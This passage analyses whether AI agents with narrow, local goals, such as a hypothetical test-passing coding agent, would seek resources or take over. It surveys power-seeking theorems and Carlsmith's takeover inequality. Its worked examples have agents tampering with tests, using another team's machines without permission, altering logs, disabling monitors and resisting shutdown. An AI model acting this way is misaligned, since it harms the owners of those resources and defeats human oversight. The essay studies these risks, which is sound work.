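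Claude and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis without needing a planet's worth of resources. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives a timeline that begins with a result OpenAI announced on 6 October and ends on 16 November, so the work took about six weeks. Grey Enlightenment's blog post *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) points out that Alpöge hasn't disclosed how much computing the work used, but it can't have been more than one company could spare. Checking the result took less computing. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes running the complete proof through two independent checking programs on the University of Waterloo's servers and having the results one day after the announcement.

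So Minsky's example was wrong about the resources this task needs, at least for an AI that can build on everything mathematicians already know. But an AI might not have known this in advance. According to Mowshowitz, forecasters in July 2026 still expected a proof in the 2040s, and just before Alpöge's announcement they expected one in about 2035. An AI that shared their uncertainty and cared only about settling the conjecture might have started collecting computers in case it needed them.

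The proof also doesn't change the question of certainty. The Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed four things: that the formal statement was the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiled, that it proved that statement, and that several independent programs accepted the proof. Two of those programs come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof. After confirming all four, the communities declared full confidence and congratulated Alpöge.

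An agent that wanted to be as certain as possible would keep checking. The guarantees for those two programs hold "relative to set theory", so they depend on the standard foundations of mathematics being free of contradictions. It is also possible, though unlikely, that every computer that ran the check made the same mistake. A mathematician will accept these doubts and move on. An agent that valued nothing else could build another computer and check again, and no number of successful checks would reduce the probability of error to exactly zero.

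Claude's behaviour also doesn't tell us how such an agent would act. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, attributes the proof to Alpöge's "judicious and patient prompting" of an unreleased model, whereas the agent would work alone and choose every action for its effect on the probability of a proof. Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, still considered the result a warning, because he thinks the methods behind it could make AI very good at anything people can test, including building better AI. That is a reason to worry about AI's capabilities, whatever the scope of its goals.

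### A model of regions and resources

Benson-Tilsen and Soares turned the argument about resources into mathematics. Their universe consists of *n* regions. Each region *i* is in some state *s*ᵢ, and at every step the agent chooses an action *a*ᵢ for it. The region's next state depends only on its current state and that action:

next *s*ᵢ = *T*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ, *s*ᵢ).

The agent also has a stock of resources. At each step it can divide them among the regions, and what it puts into a region determines which actions it can take there. An action may use up resources, return them or produce new ones. Returned and new resources go into the common stock, and the agent can use them in any region on the next step. The regions affect each other only through this stock. Resources can represent energy and matter, but also technology, since owning a machine makes new actions possible.

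The agent values the final state of the universe by adding up a separate value for each region:

*U*(*s*) = *U*₁(*s*₁) + *U*₂(*s*₂) + … + *U*ₙ(*s*ₙ).

It then chooses the possible sequence of actions that leads to the highest *U*. The agent is indifferent to region *i* if *U*ᵢ is the same whatever state the region is in. This makes local goals easy to represent. For example, the test-passing agent is indifferent to every region except the one that contains its repository.

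The results depend on what Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a "cheap lunch", a series of actions in one region that returns at least the resources it uses and, at some point, produces extra. A "free lunch" needs no resources to begin with. They compare a cheap lunch to solar panels, which take energy to make but return it later. The formal definition is stricter than this comparison because it requires the agent to get its resources back at every step.

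They prove three theorems about a region *i* that contains a cheap lunch.

- **Theorem 1.** Suppose the agent is indifferent to region *i*, and the cheap lunch needs only resources that some optimal strategy leaves unused. Then at least one optimal strategy extracts resources from region *i*.
- **Theorem 2.** Let *u* be the most that the agent can achieve in the other regions without anything from region *i*. If the agent is indifferent to region *i*, and the cheap lunch there would pay for a strategy that achieves more than *u* elsewhere, then *every* optimal strategy extracts resources from region *i*.
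- **Theorem 3.** Suppose the agent does care about region *i*, but the difference between the best and worst states of that region is worth only Δ*u*ᵢ to it. If the cheap lunch would pay for a strategy that achieves more than *u* + Δ*u*ᵢ elsewhere, then every optimal strategy still extracts resources from region *i*.

Theorem 1 is weak, because taking the resources might only tie with leaving them alone. Theorem 2 is the important one for local goals. Its proof starts from the agent's indifference to region *i*, which means that region contributes the same constant *c* to the total whatever happens there. The agent gets more than *u* + *c* if it takes the resources and at most *u* + *c* if it doesn't, so it takes them.

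Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their mathematics is not difficult and will seem trivial to anyone who already found the informal argument obvious. The model is useful mainly because it specifies the conditions under which the argument works.

### An example with two regions

A "Bit Universe", in which every region is a row of bits, illustrates the theorems. The agent can burn a bit to gain one unit of energy, but this destroys the bit permanently. It can also use one unit of energy to flip a bit from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about.

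Suppose there are two regions with eight bits each. The first is the repository, where a 1 is a passing test and a 0 is a failing one. At the start, three tests pass and five fail. The second region is the rest of the world, where all eight bits start as 1s and the agent doesn't care about any of them. The agent starts with no energy.

If the agent leaves the rest of the world alone, it has to burn some of its failing tests to repair the others. With five failing tests, it can burn two and repair two, for a total of five passing tests. Every alternative involves taking bits from outside.

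| Bits burned outside | Failing tests burned | Tests repaired | Tests passing at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| 8 | 0 | 5 | 8 |

Here *u* is 5. Since energy from outside makes a score of 8 possible, Theorem 2 applies, and every optimal strategy burns part of the rest of the world.

But it doesn't have to burn all of it. After five bits, every test passes and the agent has no use for more energy. It might burn the last three bits or leave them, since both score 8. Benson-Tilsen and Soares show that the agent will burn all of a region it is indifferent to, or all but one bit, if there are enough 0s elsewhere for it to repair. In this example, all eight tests would have to be failing at the start. The theorem therefore proves that an agent with a local goal will interfere with the outside world under certain conditions, but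 it doesn't prove that the agent will take over, because the interference could be as small as borrowing one idle computer.

The desire for certainty can close this gap, although the original model doesn't include uncertainty. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that some accident will ruin the repaired repository, and each spare bit of energy can power a backup that halves this chance. Burning the three remaining bits would reduce it to 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.125 percent. A pure maximiser would now burn all three, and another thousand if it could find them.

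Caring a little about the rest of the world may not prevent this either. In the version without accidents, if each 1 outside is worth 0.3 of a passing test to the agent, leaving the outside alone gives it 5 + 2.4 = 7.4. Burning five bits there gives it 8 + 0.9 = 8.9, so it burns them, as Theorem 3 predicts. If each outside bit were worth more than a passing test, it would leave them all alone.

### What the result depends on

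The agent in the model is a pure maximiser, so it always takes the best available strategy, however small the advantage. It judges strategies only by the final state. Effort, breaking a rule and changing things that belong to someone else don't count against a strategy unless they appear in the agent's values for the regions. Benson-Tilsen and Soares recognise that no real system can maximise perfectly, and that their model can't show when a limited agent would begin to behave like this. They expect a sufficiently powerful agent that comes close to maximising to strip the same regions if it can work out how.

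The result also requires the extra resources to be useful, meaning that the cheap lunch must let the agent achieve something better than *u*. An agent that wants paperclips almost always meets this condition. The test-passing agent meets it while the tests are failing for lack of computing power, but may stop meeting it soon afterwards. That depends on details that the phrase "local goal" leaves open, especially how long the tests must keep passing and whether the agent will settle for being nearly sure that they will. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, includes this model among several attempts to argue for power-seeking mathematically, and doubts that such theorems establish as much as people have hoped.

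The AI must also be able to take resources without using up many of its own. Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that a very powerful AI could do this because the Earth is rich in energy. Each square metre of land receives around 10 million joules of sunlight a day and holds around 100 million joules in living matter. But their second and third theorems assume that such a "cheap lunch" exists. The model can include people who react to the agent, provided the agent can predict what they will do, and if they resist well enough there may be no cheap lunch. The model also places the agent outside the universe it acts on. Benson-Tilsen and Soares explain that this lets it represent the agent's death only crudely, for example with a rule that the agent loses all its useful actions once certain regions enter certain states. Their theorems are about gaining resources, so they are a poor guide to the motives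 to protect a repository or remove a rival.

If the example were changed so that people defended the outside region, and the agent had to use one unit of energy for every bit it burned there, it would gain nothing by doing so and would make do with five passing tests. The agent might also find an easier way to get what it needs. Benson-Tilsen and Soares point out that their agent will trade with people for as long as trade gives it more than force would. They doubt that this would protect anyone from an AI much more powerful than the whole human race. But a coding agent that needs one more machine can rent one for a few dollars an hour if it has a company credit card.

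## The view that local goals leave no motive for takeover

A coding agent that can rent another machine for a few dollars has little reason to seize one. Sceptics about takeover think most AI work will be like this. If an agent's goal really is local, it can achieve nearly all of it by ordinary means, and control over the world would add too little to be worth the risk. The sceptics also think such agents can do most of the work people want from AI. This matters because harmless agents would be little comfort if companies had to build dangerous ones to get useful work done.

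### Services with a job, a budget and a deadline

The engineer K. Eric Drexler developed this idea in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. He expected advanced AI to develop as a growing range of services, such as translating documents, designing circuits or writing programs, and thought people were wrong to picture it as a single mind with its own plans for the world. Existing services would develop new ones. Together they could do whatever a single general AI could, but each would have a bounded task, with bounded time and resources to complete it.

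Drexler used Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" to challenge Bostrom's claim that certain instrumental goals help with almost any final goal. The thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. People usually cite it to explain how a brilliant AI could care about nothing but paperclips, but Drexler pointed out that a brilliant AI could equally care about something small with a deadline. An AI that only had to finish a circuit design by Friday would have no use for resources it couldn't get until the following week. Many of the instrumental goals Bostrom described wouldn't help it.

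He also argued that automating medical research doesn't require defeating humanity. An AI whose goal was to cure cancer might have a reason to kidnap people for experiments, but a collection of services could do the research without any of them having the goal of curing cancer. One service could search the literature, another could suggest compounds and a third could design trials, while people decided which trials to run.

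But a budget restrains an AI only if keeping to it is part of the AI's goal. The enchanted broomstick had a deadline and still flooded the workshop. If the goal of the service that suggests compounds is to produce the best possible list by Friday, any extra computers it can get by Thursday could help it. People might also connect the services so that each one's output starts the next, because waiting for human decisions is slow. The whole system could then pursue a much broader goal than any of its parts.

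### AI engineers and AI chief executives

In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that AI's main strength will be in short-term work. They call a goal long-term if it requires planning on the scale of a world takeover in time, complexity and the number of agents involved. By this standard, winning a chess game, designing a bridge and writing software to a specification are short-term goals, while raising a company's value over a decade is a long-term one.

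Barak and Edelman argue that humans would lose control only if someone built powerful AIs with long-term goals and these were so much more useful than short-term AIs in several key fields that anyone without them would be at a severe disadvantage. Otherwise, people could use short-term AI to defend themselves, for example by writing software that is much harder to hack. They imagine a competition between two firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers, and the other with AI in every role. They doubt that the all-AI firm would have an overwhelming advantage.

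Their main reason is that the distant future is hard for anyone to predict. Sophisticated weather models do much better than simple rules of thumb over a few days, but this advantage shrinks in longer forecasts. If business and politics work the same way, intelligence will help an AI more with designing a bridge than with planning a ten-year campaign. Barak and Edelman also cite Swedish men's scores on army entrance tests. Heads of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average and doctors about 1.2, even though the executives earned three times as much.

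The Swedish figures are weak evidence. If a chief executive needs charisma and luck as well as intelligence, selecting for charisma and luck will lower the average test score, even if more intelligence would always help. In a comment collected in *All of benedelman's Comments + Replies*, Edelman later agreed that this might be the weakest point in the essay.

The argument about prediction also has a gap. In the discussion under *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* on the forum LessWrong, the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy pointed out that economies and technology have kept growing for a long time without settling into a steady state. An AI may be unable to predict what the world will be like in ten years and still be confident that money and better technology will be useful then.

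#### What short-term training rewards

Barak and Edelman also make an argument about training that bears more directly on local goals. Suppose an AI gets a reward only at the end of a long series of steps, and each step has a 1 percent chance of leading to a dead end. About 37 percent of attempts will survive 100 steps, but only about 0.004 percent will survive 1,000. Developers therefore have a reason to reward short pieces of work, and an AI trained this way gains nothing during training by caring about what happens later. This argument was stronger in 2022, when reinforcement learning had achieved little outside games. Developers now use it to train coding agents on jobs with many steps.

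One of their examples closely resembles the test-passing agent. An AI gets a reward whenever its code passes some tests, and after its release it also writes the tests for its own future work. It could write a faulty test now, accept a low score on this task and then get high scores on many later ones. Barak and Edelman think it won't do this, because its training rewarded each task separately. They make a similar point about GPT-3, an early language model. It could have made its text very easy to predict by repeating "blah" forever, but it didn't, because its training rewarded it for predicting the next word of text written by humans.

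These examples suggest that an AI needn't sacrifice one task for the sake of later ones, but they don't show that it will behave well within a task. An agent that cares only about today's tests could still tamper with them.

Barak and Edelman say that short-term systems can't, by design, have the goal of taking over the world. This is true of final goals, but an AI could still want a takeover as a means to a small goal. A deadline makes this less likely, but Sam Marks, another participant in the discussion, described a case in which a deadline might not be enough to prevent it.

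Marks imagined an AI that writes business plans by imitating human experts. Its real goal is to make a certain number in its computer's memory as low as possible by the end of its current session, because that number measured its errors during training. It wouldn't plot to gain power, since its goal doesn't extend to later sessions. But if its plans worked so well that it gained enough resources and power to take over its computers immediately and change the number, it would have a reason to do so. Edelman asked why this was more likely than a takeover by ambitious people using short-term AI. Marks thought that people might well do the same, but he called that misuse and thought it needed different remedies. His example is contrived, but it shows that a deadline removes the motive only while a takeover would take longer than the time the AI has left.

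### How narrow systems could become less narrow

Paul Christiano replied to the essay on LessWrong, agreeing that AI would probably be best at short, well-defined decisions. He thought deliberately building narrow systems could delay the danger significantly, but he didn't think it could do so indefinitely, partly because of how companies might respond when short-term AI cheated.

Suppose a company rewards a coding AI for how well its software seems to work in the first hour after release. This favours good software, but also software that hides faults or fakes users' reports. Months later, the company discovers some of the fakes and trains the AI not to produce them. The AI may learn not to tamper with the evidence, or it may learn not to tamper in ways that people will *ever* discover. In the second case, it now cares about events far beyond the first hour. Selection could also produce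 AIs with long-term goals. If 95 percent of a company's AIs have short-term goals and cheat carelessly, while 5 percent have long-term goals and behave well for the time being, removing the cheats will leave only the 5 percent.

Christiano guessed that tampering had a 40 percent chance of becoming a significant problem if developers kept using roughly the methods of 2022. He also thought that deceptive alignment could favour long-term goals, and guessed that it had a 25 percent chance of both becoming a serious problem soon enough to matter and resisting simple fixes.

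Edelman objected that a company would have to ignore the problem Christiano was describing. He compared a misaligned AI to a dishonest employee or shoddy accounting, which can cost a company so much that it works hard to prevent them. One reply was that a company could easily train away the costly behavior without finding out what the AI had learned instead of the intended lesson. This is plausible when the symptoms are easy to remove and the cause is hard to find, but it would be much less likely if researchers had a reliable way to tell which lesson the AI had learned.

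Barak and Edelman also suggested that developers might build a powerful long-term system and then extract safe, short-term components from it. Edelman later said this would probably be extremely hard.

### An AI that isn't zealous

Katja Grace of AI Impacts questions whether useful AI needs to pursue goals relentlessly. She gives the example of a thermostat, which could be improved so that it also opens and closes the windows. With enough further improvements, it might look for any worthwhile opportunity to keep your room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit, even if that meant changing your culture or building a mining empire. All of these machines have the same local goal, but only the last has a motive for taking over the world.

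No real machine can be a perfect maximiser, because the calculations are impossibly large. Grace uses the term "pseudo-agents" for machines that push towards a goal without always taking the best opportunity to reach it. For example, an AI could keep a house very tidy by following a huge number of rules about what to do in each situation, without ever searching for a strange new way to do it.

Grace thinks companies want AI to be goal-directed because then nobody has to work out each step. An AI could do much of this work without being a maximiser. If maximisers cause trouble whenever their users describe a goal slightly wrong, users have a reason to buy an AI that pursues its goals less relentlessly. Employers, similarly, often prefer people who follow the rules to people who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways.

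This is a good argument against assuming that the market will favour the most relentless AI. But customers will avoid only the harms they notice and suffer themselves. Grace herself expects the market to favour more goal-directed AI than would be best for society, because other people will bear some of the harm. Companies also want AI that can solve problems nobody has written rules for, and an AI that searches for new solutions will sometimes find ones its users wouldn't like. And if many companies are developing AI, a few could build something much closer to a maximiser even if most make the sensible choice.

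### The demand for broad work

A broad project doesn't always require an AI with a broad goal. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith discusses a person who wants to make a billion dollars by the end of next year. They ask an AI for a plan, follow its advice and come back for the next steps. The AI's only goal is for the person to reward each answer when they receive it. It achieves this goal or fails within minutes, even though the project lasts a year. Carlsmith argues that much useful work consists of short tasks that people can check, and that AIs with short-term goals might contribute to far more ambitious projects.

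Barak and Edelman's "AI advisor" might recommend that a company sell a product at a loss to gain market share. The company's leaders could understand the reasoning and then check whether its market share grew. An "AI CEO" would instead follow a long strategy that nobody could evaluate until it was complete, so the company would have to trust the AI blindly. Barak and Edelman doubt that sensible boards would do that.

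How well the advisor works depends on whether people can judge its advice. Checking a mathematical proof is usually easier than finding one, but a plan for a company may have no equivalent of a proof. Christiano compared the problem to people with no expertise overseeing the senior engineers who build Amazon, when each engineer cares only about looking good that day. The overseers could ask the engineers to criticise one another's work, but it is hard to know how much this would help.

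Even a short task can be hard to specify. In an exchange with Barak in *All of boazbarak's Comments + Replies*, Kosoy argued that a program might meet its specification exactly and still be vulnerable to a hardware flaw that the specification didn't cover. She thought the problem was worse outside software, and asked how anyone could verify that a defence against biological attack was foolproof.

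Research programmes are also harder to break up than they look. Barak and Edelman count a scientific paper as a short-term product because readers can judge it on its own merits. A commenter on their essay offered the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about three-dimensional shapes, as a counterexample. Richard Hamilton outlined a possible way to prove it, but it wasn't obvious that his approach would be useful until Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof. An AI rewarded one paper at a time might never attempt a project like that.

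Some customers would rather hand the whole job to AI. In *Reply to Christiano on AI Risk*, the economist Robin Hanson quotes Christiano's description of an organisation run by AI that developers have trained to maximise its profit. The organisation makes and sells cheaper goods, but it also influences government policy and manipulates or extorts others. Its shareholders can keep the profits as long as they control its computers and reward.

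This organisation has a reason to seek power without any narrow goal becoming broader, because its owners gave it a task that reaches into markets and governments from the beginning. Drexler's approach could still help if the owners divided the work among services and made the main decisions themselves, but that might be slower and less profitable. Bounded AI could therefore do most of the world's work without removing the demand for broader systems. People would then need the bounded AI to help them control the broader systems.

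### From useful to catastrophic

Philosophers have looked more closely at the argument that an AI will take over because power is useful to it. Thorstad calls its three steps "Goal Realization" (power would be useful to many agents), "Goal Pursuit" (those agents are likely to pursue it) and "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit" (they are likely to pursue enough of it to permanently disempower humanity).

Goal Realization is the easiest to establish because it only concerns what would be useful to the agent. A second computer would help the test-passing agent if its tests were running out of time. Goal Pursuit also requires a prediction about what the agent will do. The agent might not act consistently on its goals, or it might have a goal that matters more to it than the tests, such as respecting other people's property.

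Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is much harder to establish, because it depends on how much power the agent wants and what it would sacrifice to get it. Most people seek some money, but very few seek control over all of humanity. Thorstad thinks this is partly because most people find the idea of ruling the world rather unappealing, not only because they expect to fail.

Some people try to fill this gap by arguing that AI will be misaligned. Thorstad replies that misalignment can be trivial. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but not a threat. To be a threat, it would have to care far too little about whether it disempowered people, or care so much about something else that it was willing to. He doesn't think the usual examples of training going wrong show misalignment nearly that severe. In one, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys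 started collecting keys and ignoring the chests.

Thorstad also doubts that language models would misunderstand their goals so badly. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research. It said no and explained why this would be wrong. The answer shows that the model could recognise an obvious moral objection, but it is much weaker evidence of what a model would do when given a difficult job and a less obvious way to cheat.

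Thorstad's argument works best for an AI that cares about many things. The test-passing agent cares only about passing tests, so it has no scruples to weigh against that goal. The best argument that it won't take over is that it would gain very little by doing so. If a real coding agent also learned to care about honesty and the law, those values might restrain it, but that would be because its goals were broader than passing tests.

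### What the power theorem counts

Thorstad's main target is the theorem by Turner and his co-authors. It concerns an agent that moves between a finite number of states and gets a reward in each. Suppose one choice offers every option that another does, once the states are relabeled. According to the theorem, the first choice is then at least as good as the second for most reward functions. This assumes that the agent can reach the states that follow each choice only by making that choice.

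"Most" here means most of the ways to distribute a given set of rewards among the possible final states. Suppose an agent can either let someone switch it off, which leaves it in one state forever, or go through a door into a room with two states, either of which it can stay in for as long as it likes. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to the three final states. The off state gets the 3 in only two of them, so going through the door is best in the other four. If the room had 99 states and all the rewards were different, going through the door would be best in 99 percent of cases.

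Thorstad first objects that avoiding shutdown falls far short of taking over the world. Turner and his co-authors only conjecture that the best strategies will also tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, which could include saving whales.

He then imagines replacing the off state with "Dreamland", a huge network of harmless states in which the agent does things like count sheep and from which it can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. If that correctly predicts what agents will do, Dreamland is an easy way to make AI safe. But anyone who thinks a clever agent would treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same can no longer use the number of states to predict what the agent will do.

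Thorstad also questions what we can infer from the count about a particular agent. He would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values he gives to those two outcomes would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. Similarly, developers train an AI in environments they have chosen, at least roughly, to produce the behaviour they want, rather than assigning its rewards at random.

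If the test-passing agent's only goal is a local one, that its tests pass at five o'clock, then it is equally satisfied by every state of the world in which they pass, whether it rules the world or someone has switched it off. If the tests will pass in all three states in the example, the agent has no reason to prefer the door.

Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár offer a partial answer in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). They consider only goals consistent with the rewards an agent got in training. Under some simplifying assumptions, they prove that an agent that has learned one of these goals is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. This makes the argument rely less on the assumption that goals are completely random. But training may still make some of the remaining goals much more likely than others, and it could favour ones that give the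 agent no reason to avoid shutdown.

### When power is worth having

In *Instrumental divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asks what we could predict about a rational agent without knowing what it wants. He finds that it would tend to leave less to chance, keep its existing desires and choose options that gave it more choices later. He doesn't find a similar tendency to acquire resources. He also argues that disempowering people might reduce an AI's options, for example by leaving it fewer agents to interact with.

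Gallow also warns that the claim that power is useful can be true by definition. If power means the ability to pursue your ends effectively and without drawbacks, of course it is useful, but we learn very little from saying so.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney defends part of the original claim. He imagines an agent choosing between paths that lead to further choices. Each path lets the agent produce a range of probabilities for the possible outcomes, and a wider range means more power. Tarsney assumes that the agent maximises expected value and that we have no reason to think it favours any particular outcome.

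Tarsney proves that the agent is more likely to choose one path over another if it offers everything the other does and more. When the wider range also extends beyond the narrower one in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose the wider one, because it can always shift a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more.

The stronger result applies to local goals too. The test-passing agent prefers passing to failing, so it will choose a path that lets it make passing slightly more likely, even if it doesn't care about anything else on that path. This is the best mathematical support for the claim that a local goal is enough to give an AI a motive for takeover. But Tarsney acknowledges that real choices rarely, if ever, meet his condition, because gaining one option usually means giving up another.

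He also proves that no general measure of power can rank every pair of choices so as to predict which one such an agent will prefer. An example with four outcomes shows why. One path lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The other path lets it give one outcome a probability of 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each.

| Agent | Chance of a good outcome if it rules one out | Chance if it makes one more likely | Better path |
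|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes are good and one is bad | 1 | 5/6 | Rule one out |
| Hard to please: one outcome is good and three are bad | 1/3 | 1/2 | Make one more likely |

Neither path gives more power in a sense that matters to both agents. An agent with a modest local goal will often be like the first agent, since it can accept almost any future in which its task succeeds and mainly wants to prevent a few specific failures.

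Tarsney thinks the claim becomes more useful for prediction when an AI has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, meaning it could bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most agents in his model would find this tempting, unless they can already expect a very good result without seeking power or seeking it would require great sacrifices. If future AIs live in a world with many powerful rivals, as people do now, he thinks knowing that power is useful may not help us much to predict what they will do.

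An AI could also gain power without taking it from anyone. Tarsney gives the example of friends ordering a pizza, each of whom would happily accept any topping another suggested. Each of them has complete power over the pizza. Conflict becomes likely when they want different toppings and nobody will give way.

Tarsney allows that an AI could be averse to seeking power, and he doesn't try to show that AI will have dangerous goals. But he notes that even a 50 percent chance that the first superintelligent AI would seek power is more than enough to worry about. The test-passing agent fits his exception if it can already expect its tests to pass. If it puts the chance of that at 99.99 percent, and a failed takeover would mean that the tests failed too, it should try to gain absolute power only if the takeover's chance of failing is below one in ten thousand.

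## How much a takeover must offer before a local goal favours it

An agent that wants its tests to pass would be foolish to risk a takeover if they will almost certainly pass anyway, but it has much less to lose if they will almost certainly fail. Whether it has a motive for takeover therefore depends on how well it would do without one, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and what would happen if the attempt failed.

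Carlsmith separates these considerations with the example of an employee who could hack her company's payment system and steal about $10 million. She thinks her chance of getting away with it is roughly 50 percent. If she succeeds, she will have to move abroad and live under a false identity. Her decision depends on how happy she is with her job and salary ("satisfaction"), how much she wants $10 million on those terms ("ambition"), how much she minds lying and stealing ("inhibition"), and how much she wants to avoid a failed attempt, which could end with the police at her door ("failure aversion"). Carlsmith thinks an AI deciding whether to seize power would weigh the same things.

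### The trade-off as an inequality

Suppose the AI puts a value on each outcome. Let *N* be the value of its best option without a takeover, *S* the value of having taken over, and *F* the value of having tried and failed. Let *c* be the cost, by the AI's own standards, of what it would have to do on the way to success, and *p* its estimate of the chance of success. The AI prefers takeover when

*p*(*S* − *c*) + (1 − *p*)*F* > *N*.

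*N* represents satisfaction, *S* ambition and *c* inhibition, while a low *F* means strong failure aversion. The cost *c* applies only to success because anything the AI dislikes about a failed attempt is already part of *F*. As long as *S* − *c* is greater than *F*, the condition becomes

*p* > (*N* − *F*) / (*S* − *c* − *F*).

For the test-passing agent, the value of an outcome is the probability that its tests pass. For the bug-hating agent, let 1 be the value of controlling the world and cleaning up all its software. The two scales aren't comparable, but this doesn't matter because multiplying all of one agent's values by the same number leaves its threshold for *p* unchanged.

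The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| Agent | *N* | *S* | *F* | *c* | *p* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-passing agent whose work is going well | 0.98 | 0.999 | 0 | 0 | About 98% |
| The same agent with a slight inhibition | 0.98 | 0.999 | 0 | 0.02 | No *p* is enough |
| Bug-hating agent | 0.001 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1% |
| Test-passing agent stuck on a task it can't solve honestly | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 2% |

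When its work is going well, the test-passing agent can gain at most 0.019 from a takeover. A slight dislike of deceiving people cancels that gain, because a successful takeover is then worth only 0.979, less than the 0.98 the agent can get from ordinary work. The same dislike hardly affects the bug-hating agent, whose threshold rises from 0.1 percent to 0.102 percent. Weak scruples are therefore likely to give developers much more protection if an AI's goal is local.

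The stuck agent also has a local goal, but its threshold is much closer to the bug-hating agent's. It is failing, so it has little to lose. Its *S* is only 0.5 because some problems would remain hard even for an agent with all the world's computers.

These thresholds depend heavily on *F*. If the owners caught the first agent attempting a takeover, they might switch it off and give the repository to another agent, which could well get the tests to pass. An agent that cared only about the tests wouldn't mind which agent got them to pass. If *F* were 0.9 instead of 0, the first agent's threshold would fall from 98 percent to about 81 percent. And if a failed attempt left the stuck agent with the same 1 percent chance it had before, any chance of a successful takeover would make the attempt worthwhile.

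The AI also acts on its own estimate of *p*, which may be wrong. Redwood Research points out that current AIs confidently attempt problems they can't reliably complete. An agent that overestimated its chances in the same way might attempt a takeover that was almost certain to fail. So a high threshold makes an attempt less likely, but can't rule one out.

Mathematical work on power-seeking hasn't yet produced realistic values for these quantities. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney says it would be most interesting to know how often an AI would seek power when its chance of success was limited and failure would be costly. Finding out would require well-founded assumptions about its goals and the risks it would face.

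### A smaller theft

An agent usually has options between takeover and good behaviour. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* applies the same analysis to these options, such as interfering with shutdown or seeking a moderate amount of extra resources.

Suppose the stuck agent could use another team's machines without permission. It has a 90 percent chance of getting away with this, and the extra machines would then give it a 40 percent chance of passing its tests. If the other team catches it, the tests fail. The theft is worth 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 to the agent, compared with 0.01 for honest work. A takeover is worth 0.5*p*, so it beats the theft only if *p* exceeds 72 percent, up from 2 percent when honest work was the only alternative.

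In general, let *q* be the chance that a small grab succeeds and *G* its value if it does. If failure is worth nothing and the agent has no inhibitions, takeover is better than the grab only when

*p* / *q* > *G* / *S*.

With a local goal, *G* is often close to *S*, because a few extra machines can do most of what a planet full of them could. Takeover then has to be nearly as likely to succeed as the grab, which is a demanding requirement for a plan to overpower humanity. By contrast, if the same machines doubled what the bug-hating agent could achieve, from 0.001 to 0.002, the grab would be worth 0.0018 and takeover would be better at any *p* above 0.18 percent.

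Inhibitions and deadlines usually favour the small grab too, because borrowing a machine takes minutes and violates fewer scruples than disempowering everyone on Earth. So if an agent with a local goal misbehaves at all, it will usually prefer the smallest grab that gives it enough.

However, the amount of power the agent needs may grow. If the other team notices that its machines are busy, the agent may have to alter the logs, and then disable the program that monitors them. At each stage, confessing could mean losing the machines and going back to a 1 percent chance. Carlsmith allows that a takeover could begin with AIs that want only somewhat more freedom or resources, although he expects that they would eventually aim at takeover directly. An agent with a short task may well finish before then, but one that has to protect a repository for years might not.

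### When takeover is nearly free

A local goal gives the least protection against an AI that could take over with almost no risk or effort. Bostrom calls a lead in technology and other resources a "decisive strategic advantage" when it is large enough to let an AI dominate the world completely. Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments for AI takeover risk depend heavily on the even stronger assumption that an AI could take over very easily and in many different ways.

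These two features affect different terms in the inequality. If takeover is easy, *p* is close to 1 and the AI can almost ignore the consequences of failure. If there are many ways to take over, *c* may be close to 0, because an AI with a strong aversion to lying or killing can look for a plan that avoids both, or at least avoids what it counts as lying or killing. If both are true, the AI will favour takeover even if *S* is only slightly greater than *N*.

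Bostrom also describes a more extreme version of his recounting paperclip AI, which has to make only one paperclip and takes over the world to be more certain that it has succeeded. Carlsmith finds the example silly, but thinks it shows that Bostrom imagines takeover having almost no downside for the AI. If *F* and *c* are both 0, the highest chance of failure the AI will accept is (*S* − *N*)/*S*. An AI that could use takeover to raise its confidence that it had made the paperclip from 0.999999 to 0.9999999 would attempt it only if the chance of failure was below about nine in ten million.

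The scope of an AI's goals matters less as its advantage grows. Under the thresholds in the table, and if no smaller theft is possible, only the bug-hating agent would attempt a takeover with a 1 percent chance of success. At 50 percent, the stuck agent would also attempt one, and at 99 percent, the agent whose work was going well would too, provided it had no inhibitions. This helps explain why people who expect a single AI to become overwhelmingly powerful often see little safety in small goals.

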